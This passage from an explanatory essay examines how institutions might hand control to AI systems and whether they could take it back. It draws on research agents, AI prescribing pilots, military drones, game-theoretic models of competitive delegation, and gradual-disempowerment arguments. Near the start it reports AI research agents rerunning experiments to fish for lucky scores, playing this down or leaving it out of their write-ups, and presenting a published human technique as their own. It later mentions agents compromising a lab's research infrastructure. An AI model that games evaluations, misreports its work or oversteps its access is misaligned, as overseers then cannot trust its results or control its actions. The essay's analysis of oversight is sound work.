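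Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs so that they would eventually get a good score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own.

Newer models did better, with some help from memory. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in its training data, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique, without acknowledging this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the human paper's result, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to come up with.

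The test used a single human invention, and newer models have since replaced the two that had never seen it. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than those from a year ago would have. The test is therefore a poor guide to what agents will do next year, but a useful check on the larger claims about what they can do this year. It also doesn't contradict METR, because an assistant that produces no good ideas of its own could still double a lab's pace if it could test everyone else's in an afternoon.

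The misleading write-ups matter more for control than the low scores do. They suggest that a research manager, unlike the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, can't yet know how far to trust her agents. Someone has to check each result, which uses up some of the time the agents saved.

Governments and voters have even less information, since they depend on what the companies choose to publish. In its September report, OpenAI favored requiring itself and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. The figures it publishes now would be a reasonable start. It would also help to know how much of the agents' work people checked before the company used it, and how often they rejected it.

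### Prescriptions, purchasing and drones

Outside the AI companies, how much authority an AI system has often depends little on how hard its work is. In a pilot that Utah approved, an AI system from the company Nolla Health began issuing new prescriptions for acne on 5 October 2026, without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Human review loosens in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after it has made them for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

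So the physician can veto decisions at first, then can only correct mistakes afterwards, and finally doesn't see most decisions. The early stages can provide evidence that the system is reliable, but the samples are small. If the physician found no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be nearly 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 cases without a mistake about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, the rate could still be about 0.6% after 500 cases without a mistake. That is probably good enough for acne creams. A patient who reacts badly can stop using the cream and see a doctor, and Utah can end the pilot while plenty of doctors still know how to treat acne. It would be much less reassuring for blood thinners. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

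In public administration, Albania's Diella remains the obvious example, but it adds almost nothing to the total, because officials still make the decisions.

The Pentagon is still setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). An "autonomous" drone might fly itself to a place where an officer then approves each strike, or it might select and attack targets on its own. A single command could oversee either kind, so its creation is evidence that the US military takes such machines seriously, but not that it has left the decision to kill to them. Once these drones are in use, people's ability to stop one will depend partly on practical matters such as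 the radio link. An officer with the authority to call off an attack may be unable to do so because the enemy is jamming the signal.

### Authority and the cost of stopping

An AI system can complete a high share of its tasks and still have very little authority. OpenAI's research agents do work that few people could do, but people decide what to do with it. Utah's acne system does work that any family doctor can do, yet in the pilot's last stage most patients will receive its prescriptions without a doctor's approval. OpenAI's agents are far ahead by the usual measures of AI progress, but the acne system has more effective authority over its narrow subject.

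A case where someone had to stop gives better evidence of how easily people could stop using AI than hours of use do. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated software environments for training. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, so the company had stopped an important part of its research when it already relied on agents a good deal.

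It was only a partial stop, because some work resumed under tighter controls. OpenAI imposed another restriction in August, after finding early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and limited the work to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in this kind of training fell by 59.2%. Other models' use rose by about 85% of the amount Astra had lost, so the total almost stayed the same. The company could restrict one model without much disruption, which is encouraging for control of that model, but this is much less evidence about whether it could do without agents altogether.

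Delegation differs from a handover in how much people would lose by taking the work back. The closest thing to an estimate of that loss comes from a question OpenAI asked 101 people for its November report. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The real figure could be much lower, since respondents didn't have to dismiss anyone. A team that values its agents this highly can still switch them off, though it would want a very good reason.

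## Why institutions might delegate more than they want to

A research team can switch off its AI agents if it is willing to work more slowly, but that gets harder if a rival team keeps its own running. Competitive pressure like this is the usual reason people expect institutions to let AI make most important decisions, even if nobody in them wants to hand over control.

Two banks that lend to small businesses might use AI systems that assess each application in a minute, but still make a loan officer approve every decision, which takes two days. If one bank drops this step, it can answer applicants the same afternoon, charge them a little less and take customers from the other bank. The other bank then drops the step too. Neither has an advantage any more, and both have lost a safeguard they wanted.

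This happens only if AI decides faster or more cheaply than people without doing much worse, human approval adds enough delay or expense for customers to notice, and the bank that drops approval gains by it. Both banks must also prefer that everyone keep human approval, because otherwise the change is ordinary progress. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects a tipping point after which relying on human decisions no longer makes sense because AI makes better ones. Even a bank without rivals might then stop asking its officers, but it would be delegating as much as it wanted to.

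### A game with two firms

The table shows what one firm earns, in invented units, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps human approval | 3 | 1 |
| Firm delegates | 4 | 2 |

The firm earns more by delegating, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps approval, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival delegates. Game theorists call delegating a dominant strategy. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both firms delegate and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by keeping approval. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and firms can be stuck in it even if they understand it.

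Suppose the government fines any firm that delegates, and the fine is 2. Delegating then earns 2 if the rival keeps approval and 0 if it doesn't, while keeping approval still earns 3 and 1 in the same two cases. Both firms therefore keep approval and earn 3 each without paying the fine, so they might even lobby for it.

Any fine above 1 would work if the government caught every offender. If it caught only half of them, the fine would have to be above 2, because offenders would pay only half of it on average. Catching them could be difficult, because a bank's loan officers could sign every file without reading it.

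The government also has to know roughly how much firms gain by delegating, since a fine of 2 won't deter a firm that gains 5. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) addresses a similar problem. It models a firm developing a technology that may be dangerous and irreversible, where people learn about the danger partly by developing it further and partly by waiting. In the model, a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn works whatever the firm's preferences are. A cap on delegation might likewise work without the government knowing how much firms gain, though inspectors would still have to check that firms comply.

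Firms might also keep approval without a government requiring it, because they compete again every year. Suppose each firm keeps approval until the other drops it, and then delegates forever. A firm that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so it loses more than it gains if it values next year's profit at more than half as much as this year's. This works only if each firm can tell when the other has cheated. It also fails if the firms think this year's winner will take the whole market, because then there are no later years to worry about. Frontier AI companies describe a similar position, which *Who Can Say No?* summarizes as each company being able to slow its own work but not the others'.

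### The race to build it first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with only one prize, in which n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

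A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

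s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and two teams that hate each other (e = 1), safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two teams were only half as hostile, they would take full precautions and there would be no disaster at all. A larger μ also reduces the danger, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

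Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes disaster more likely. With the same two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if each team knows its own capability, and stays at two thirds if each knows both. When both capabilities are public, the leading team can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. The lead averages one third, so the level of safety does too.

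This complicates the case for AI companies publishing how fast they are progressing, but the teams in the model share information only about capability. If they could also see each other's precautions, they could make an agreement and check that everyone kept it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a solution, but their formulas describe what happens without one.

In the model, precautions make a disaster less likely but never help a team win. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that real teams may need some safety to build anything effective. This seems right for ordinary reliability, since a coding agent that deletes databases would lose customers. The objection is less convincing for dangers that appear only after a product has sold well.

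The model covers precautions taken during development, while a handover concerns who makes decisions afterwards. The two overlap in companies that use AI to do AI research. A lab that stops checking its agents' work to stay ahead in the race both skips a precaution and gives up some control.

### Competition without a culprit

In the race model, somebody chooses to be reckless. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks that looking for a reckless party can miss the cause of the problem. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several versions of a story about what he calls the production web. In one, companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with each other, too fast for regulators to follow. Their goods are cheap and plentiful,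 so it is hard to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies and can't stop them.

In another version, engineers are the first to automate their jobs. In a third, banks automate to keep up. Governments demand better reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries follow or fall behind. All the versions end the same way. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competition keeps the companies in the production web moving in a similar way, so reforming or shutting down one of them would change little. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure and designing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other.

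Institutions might delegate more than they want to even if their AI systems really serve them. Such systems might well warn their owners, or negotiate a truce with other companies' systems, but owners could still ignore the warnings. Suppose a board finds that its weekly meetings with its AI chief executive are slowing the company down, and tells the system to carry on without the meetings. The system could warn the board that it will understand the board's wishes less well, and then obey. Any board that did this would get less of what it wanted, even though its system had followed instructions.

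That explains how oversight could decline. It doesn't explain why the boards would go on failing to reach an agreement for years, as the danger became obvious, with excellent negotiators at their disposal. The stories end in human extinction, as the companies use up farmland, water and oxygen. This is much harder to believe than the loss of oversight, because the owners would need food and air too. (Jan Kulveit and co-authors later extended the argument about lost influence to culture and the state, without relying on this ending.)

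Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes an argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that doesn't depend on anyone's decisions being rational. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He argues that AI agents meet all three, since companies will use many different agents, build new ones from old ones, and copy those that do well.

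Hendrycks expects the agents that spread fastest to have weak scruples. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, and another might tell its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it will tend to earn more. Human checks disappear in a similar way. Overseers examine an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. Hendrycks calls the resulting agents "selfish", meaning only that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whatever they intend.

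One weakness of the argument is that its conditions for selection are easy to meet. Hendrycks applies them to web browsers, which evolved to block pop-ups because users liked that. Dog breeders also select among animals that vary and inherit their traits, and dogs are mostly obedient. The outcome of selection depends on who is selecting and what they can see. If customers and courts can tell which agents break the law, honest agents may spread faster. But Hendrycks points out that an agent that only appears useful can also spread. The agents that reran experiments until they got a good score by chance show why this is a real worry.

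The argument also gives little basis for estimating how quickly delegation would spread. Suppose firms that delegate start with 10% of a market. If they grow 20% a year faster than the others, they will have half of it in about 12 years. If they grow 2% faster, it will take about 111 years, which leaves plenty of time to pass a law. Hendrycks thinks AI could go through many generations in minutes, but market share would shift more slowly where customers take time to switch firms, as they do with banks.

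### Slow adoption and accountable people

The best-known case against all this is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to take decades to do so. Factories gained little from electric motors for a long time, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked.

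They doubt that AI will soon make better decisions than people where mistakes do serious harm. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its warning could come after the doctor had begun treatment. Developers of self-driving cars needed over two decades to improve them through driving and learning, a process a chess program can complete in hours, because the developers had to avoid crashes.

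Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the pessimists about the drawbacks of human approval. They write that when a person must approve every AI decision, the person usually ends up "acting as a rubber stamp" or the system loses to a less safe competitor. But they regard this as an extreme kind of oversight. A company can also audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behavior, limit its access, and build in circuit breakers like those that halt trading after a sudden crash. The bank in the example could have its officers check the largest loans and a random sample of the rest. This range of alternatives is probably the best reply to the two-firm game, which offers only two options. The bank's approach works as long as the sample is large enough and the officers can still recognize a bad loan.

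They also dispute that the careless firm wins. Among self-driving companies, Waymo was the most cautious and did best. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its license, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But the sample is only four companies, including Tesla, whose outcome is still undecided, and caution didn't prevent every problem. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that American regulators investigated Waymo in 2026 because its cars had passed stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software, but officials in Austin reported more incidents after an earlier update. More importantly, Cruise fell behind partly because regulators took away its license, so the example doesn't show that markets reward safety on their own. It looks more like the two-firm game with the fine already in place.

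The most important part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is accountability. Their *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) compares software work to a sandwich, in which people decide what to build, write it, and then check it and answer for it. AI has reduced the middle layer, the writing. The outer layers remain because somebody has to understand the system and take the blame if it fails, and they argue that law and shared norms can keep people in that role even if AI becomes reliable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so better systems won't remove them.

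But a law can make somebody accountable without giving that person control. *No One to Blame* (2026), based on interviews with people who work on AI, describes systems that run too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. One engineer said it was hard to "point the finger at someone". The law also isn't clearly moving in the direction Narayanan and Kapoor want. According to AIhub, the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and a proposal to revise its AI Act would delay serious enforcement to 2027–2028.

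### What the employment figures measure

So far, employment figures fit the slow view, and AI's main effect seems to be slower hiring. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. In the first full year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had, making AI a stated reason for 46 of about 25,000 job losses. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI.

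Jobs are a poor measure of delegation, though. A bank could keep all its loan officers and let them approve everything the system recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor cite better evidence, a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but software releases by only 30%. They take this to mean that human judgment still limits how much a team can deliver. That is probably true, but a company with so much more code waiting for release might be tempted to save time by having people check less of it.

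Skipping the checks also creates problems. In a dataset of open-source projects, AI-written code that developers accepted with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers volunteered their data, so the exact number may not apply elsewhere. A company that had to pay for such flaws would have a good reason to keep checking, at least until the rate fell.

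### Fast delegation in a few places

Average use of AI can stay low even if a handful of institutions hand over all their decisions. In August 2024, more than two years ago, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a country with 160 million workers, 10,000 people who left all their decisions to AI would raise that share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, yet it would matter a great deal if they worked at the frontier AI companies or in a military headquarters.

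The pressure to delegate is clearest in AI research, where tools improve quickly, few regulations apply, and companies believe they are in a race. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That claim looks much less certain now that Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for a large part of the increase. They could answer that hospitals and courts will still adopt AI slowly, however fast laboratories improve it. But slow adoption elsewhere would not keep people in control of decisions inside the laboratories. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, makes the related point that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they may not stay gradual.

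Individual government officials can adopt AI faster than their agencies do. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that government would probably lag behind. For example, agencies that had cut staff couldn't spend the savings on AI, because AI came out of a separate technology budget. But he said every young staffer he knew took advice from AI, and some drafted statutes with it. None of this use would appear in a survey of government software contracts. Staffers often used personal accounts, because freedom of information laws might make conversations on official ones public.

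Even the slow view leaves room for a lot of delegation. In an interview, Narayanan described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI, according to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with his published views because the executives would remain accountable. They would have formal authority, but whether they had any effective authority would depend on how often they disagreed with the AI and overruled it.

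### What the game leaves out

In the two-firm game, customers don't mind delegation. Suppose instead that many borrowers prefer a bank where a person reviews their application, so a firm that delegates alone earns 2.5 instead of 4, while the other payoffs stay the same. Keeping human approval is then the best response to a rival that keeps it (3 against 2.5), and delegating is still the best response to a rival that delegates (2 against 1). It is therefore stable for both firms to keep approval or for both to delegate. Which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and a public promise or an industry standard might be enough to keep human review in place. If review attracted so many customers that a firm keeping it earned more than 2 against a delegating rival, delegation wouldn't spread at all.

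Firms are also less calculating than the players in game theory. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticizes treating AI and society as a contest between perfectly rational agents. It follows the political scientist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who held that people with limited information usually settle for something good enough. An organization that settles in this way may keep its loan officers for years because nobody has got around to changing the procedure.

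Firms may also cut staff for no good reason. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. If executives overestimate AI or how far ahead their rivals are, firms could delegate too much even where it gains them nothing. The belief that rivals are winning by delegating is enough to create competitive pressure, and such beliefs spread easily.

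The people who lose most may not be players in the game. Suppose both banks earned 5 by delegating, while the harm fell on borrowers who were unfairly rejected. The banks would have no dilemma and would fight any fine. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this is an old problem. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies all competed by neglecting safety, and such races ended when regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. These cases are good evidence that governments can stop firms from delegating too much. They are much weaker evidence about governments themselves, which have no regulator above them, and *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly excludes military AI. In 2025, Ball worried that the American military would adopt AI too slowly. But if two air forces were ever in the same position as the two banks, nobody could fine the one that stopped consulting its officers.

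## Why delegated control might be hard to take back

A bank that regretted dropping human approval of loans could hire loan officers again, though its applicants would wait longer and pay a little more. Taking back control might be much harder for a whole country, because by then its people might have lost their means of making companies and officials listen to them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that delegated control could become hard to take back even if no AI system seeks power. Institutions serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. But the paper suggests it may matter even more that institutions have always needed people to run them. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

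People's influence over the economy comes mostly from wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers. Cafés sell coffee because people who want coffee earn the money to buy it. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people would have less say over what companies produce. They might still grow richer through benefits or stocks while their share of total spending fell, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would have to bid against AI companies for land and energy, and could no longer afford necessities.

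States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. If a government treats its citizens badly enough, its soldiers may refuse orders. It wouldn't face that risk with machines that always obey.

Culture has also depended on people. Beliefs and customs spread only from person to person, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can write stories, recommend them and even be the audience, so a harmful belief might keep spreading however many people it hurt. This part of the argument is the hardest to test, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an outside standard for measuring how well many of these systems serve people.

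Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can spread damage to each other through the same connections that let them correct each other. The state can regulate companies and public opinion can guide the state, but the tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the state pays people who have lost their wages, they keep their income but now depend on the state.

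### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a country raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and purchases. Twenty years later AI does most of the work. The state now raises $200 billion, $180 billion of it from the profits of AI companies, and sends everyone a monthly payment larger than their old wage. By most measures the country is doing very well.

But people have much less to withhold. A month-long general strike could once have cost the treasury almost 7% of its yearly revenue, and now it would cost less than 1%. If the AI companies threatened to leave, 90% of that revenue would be at risk.

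The government also has less reason to spend money on its people. Educating a future engineer used to pay for itself through her taxes. The government might still fund schools because voters like them, but cutting them would no longer reduce its income. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed people's money and service. The police now use AI systems to predict where protests will start, and few human officers remain who might side with the crowd.

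Elections could continue while politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. A party might then win by promising to give half of the work back to people. This would cost about $90 billion of the state's $200 billion, and the same money would pay for the monthly payments its voters live on. Hardly anyone would have done the work for twenty years. The party could legally keep its promise, but it could easily lose the next election before the new arrangement worked.

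The closest real comparison is with rentier states, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe these governments as more independent of their citizens and able to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has earned enormous sums from it and remained a democracy. This is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a large new source of income. But Norway still needed its people's work and taxed their wages. No country has yet tested whether such institutions can survive when the state needs neither its people's taxes nor their labor.

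### Companies a government can't refuse

The example assumes that the state can tax AI companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a worst case, rather than a forecast, in which many governments find this difficult because the companies are based mainly in the United States and China and can move their profits to tax havens.

In his scenario, Western governments badly need economic growth and fear losing to China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and support them with public money. The companies can then borrow more cheaply than others and buy up their suppliers. They can also raise prices for customers who have come to depend on them, which economists call the hold-up problem.

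An AI company gains power over a customer when the customer's decision to replace staff with AI is hard to reverse. Suppose an accounting firm saves $5 million a year by replacing a department with AI. Before dismissing anyone, the firm would refuse a price that wiped out the saving. Afterwards, going back would mean losing the saving and also spending $12 million to rebuild the department, which is $4 million a year over three years. Over that period, the firm would lose less money by paying up to $9 million a year more for the AI than by going back.

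A government could end up in the same position. As people lost their jobs, income tax revenue would fall just when more of them needed support. Carvalho expects the state to make a deal with the AI companies, which would gain influence over how it spends the money. The companies could also cut off a firm, or even a country, that displeased them, much as workers could strike before they lost their jobs.

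Much of this danger depends on there being only a few sellers. An accounting firm with ten suppliers to choose from would have little to fear from any of them. Carvalho accepts that the danger would shrink if advanced AI became cheap to develop and run, which he thought more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable, inexpensive model in January 2025.

Carvalho's second argument doesn't depend on concentration. European elites gave ordinary people votes and welfare partly because unrest threatened their safety and their factories. If machines did the work and guarded the factories, elites would lose both reasons. Carvalho fears they might then leave everyone else in poverty. That seems too pessimistic, because if AI made goods very cheap, even slightly generous owners could support everyone at little cost. But the people who depended on that generosity would have little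 control over its terms.

### Skills that people stop using

A government that wanted to give work back to people would also need people who could do it. The best-known evidence that AI can erode professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

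In late 2021 the centers began using software that marks possible polyps on the screen. It ran on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months or so before and after it arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the change.

Before the centers installed the software, their doctors found a cancer or an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the rate on days without the software was 22.4% (145 of 648 patients). The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. On days with the software, the rate was 25.3%, so there was no sign that the centers found more than before installing it.

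Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI help become less attentive without it. But the mix of patients may also have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022 and the centers used the free time to examine many more people from their waiting lists. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the doctors became less skilled or just hurried. They still found about as many advanced adenomas per examination, the kind that matter most for preventing cancer.

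*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence other than the Polish result that doctors lose skill in this way.

A Norwegian trial gives a better idea of whether such a loss would last. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimeters wide.

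| | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution. The Norwegian result suggests that a period of working without the software might be a solution.

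The trial also has weaknesses. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, and they may have improved through practice over the roughly two years they took part. Even so, the trial makes the loss of skill look more like something people can recover from than a permanent change. But every doctor in both studies had learned the job without the software, so neither study can show what would happen to doctors who had used it since their first day, or show who would teach them if they needed to manage without it.

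Carvalho is more worried about people who never learn a skill. He describes a student deciding whether to study programming after Google DeepMind's AlphaCode went from matching the typical entrant in coding contests to beating 85% of entrants. If enough students decided against it, the same program might beat 95% of the next generation without improving. Employers would then have more reason to automate, and students even less reason to learn. Chess players didn't give up when computers became unbeatable, but few of them play for a living.

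People might lose the skill of making decisions even if AI always acted in their interests. Krook compares this to conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't manage their own affairs. People could decide for themselves and get worse results, or they could follow the AI's advice. If they followed its advice for long enough, their own decisions would probably get worse, and each year they would have more to lose by deciding for themselves.

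### Why people might resist

In all of these accounts, people are rather passive. Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this implausible in *Why do we need social singularity?* He mainly criticizes the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses.

Jedlička mainly objects that these scenarios contain only positive feedback, in which each loss leads to more losses. They lack negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. He thinks this is because they treat technology as the main cause of events and give too little weight to people's ability to organize and fight back. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can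 decide not to walk through.

Jedlička gives several reasons to expect resistance. People act on what they believe is happening, right or wrong. A healthy bank can fail because its customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of AI could change laws long before AI did what people feared.

Such beliefs can also turn into movements. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI, and a few activists have gone on hunger strike. Many workers whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the Luddites were.

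People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often become determined to get it back, which psychologists call reactance. An AI system that steered people's lives too closely might provoke this reaction. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions. Jedlička expects the European Union, which has stronger protections for workers, and China, where the Communist Party tightly controls the economy, to follow different paths from the United States. A handover would then proceed at different speeds in different places, and might not happen everywhere.

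He calls the most dramatic form of this reaction a "social singularity". It would happen when people's expectation of the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI progress becomes explosive, grew strong enough to redirect AI development. This could happen before the technological singularity itself. If enough people believed that AI was about to take control, that belief might lead them to prevent it.

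This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks a slow handover is inevitable, but it is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and redistribution and argue that these may shift the problem rather than solve it. They also say people can still intervene. Some of the forces Jedlička describes would make reversal harder. He expects some people to grow attached to AI companions, and employees of AI companies to defend their livelihoods. He also points out that early choices can constrain a society for a long time, as the choice of railway gauge did.

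Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, that current protests are too small to stop AI, and that crushing an uprising can leave the existing order stronger. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

That delay matters because, as Carvalho points out, unrest worked in the past when elites needed workers. A strike by programmers would hold up a great deal of work today, but none once AI had replaced them. So resistance could well keep a country from becoming dependent on AI, but it would have much less chance of ending the dependence later. Which argument is right depends on whether resistance or dependence comes first, and neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and colleagues can say which will.

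### Votes, courts and property

People could keep all their legal rights after delegating control to AI, but those rights would not necessarily give them effective authority. Voters could still elect a new government, courts could still strike down its decisions, and owners could still tell their companies what to do.

Votes are probably the most useful of the three. Voters don't have to understand an AI system to reject it, and one election can give a government the power to change the law. In the example of the state that lives on AI profits, the party that wanted change won, but it had difficulty because its own supporters would have had to pay for the change.

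Courts have a harder task. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to draft and interpret more and more of the law, until people can't understand it without AI. A judge might then have to ask one AI system whether another had broken the rules, and she would also need somebody to enforce her ruling.

Owning property protects people's influence less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose a group owns half of an economy, and the group's property grows by 2% a year while everything else grows by 10%. After 20 years the group owns about 18%, although nobody has taken anything from it. People who owned shares in the AI companies would avoid this. But if only a few people owned shares, everyone else would still lose their influence.

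Legal rights still matter a lot while officials and soldiers are human, because people use the law to decide whom to obey in a crisis. A president who ignored a court would need officials and soldiers who were willing to ignore it too.

### Costly and impossible reversals

Taking back control is impossible, rather than just difficult, if no sacrifice would be enough, either because nobody could do the work in time or because someone could use force to stop people.

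Japan's experience with nuclear power shows that a country can stop using a technology it relies on, though at a high cost. At the start of 2011 it got roughly a quarter of its electricity from 54 reactors. After the Fukushima accident that March, the remaining reactors shut down one after another for routine inspections, and local governments were unwilling to let them restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two operated again for about a year, and then Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015.

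This was very hard on Japan. In the summer of 2011 the government ordered large electricity users in the Tokyo area to cut their peak use by 15%. Japan imported much more gas and oil, electricity prices rose, and the country had its first yearly trade deficit in about three decades. But it kept supplying electricity because it still had other power stations and people who knew how to run them. It also helped that reactors had to stop for inspection about every 13 months. Officials could end the dependence by refusing to let them restart, whereas most software keeps running until somebody decides to stop it.

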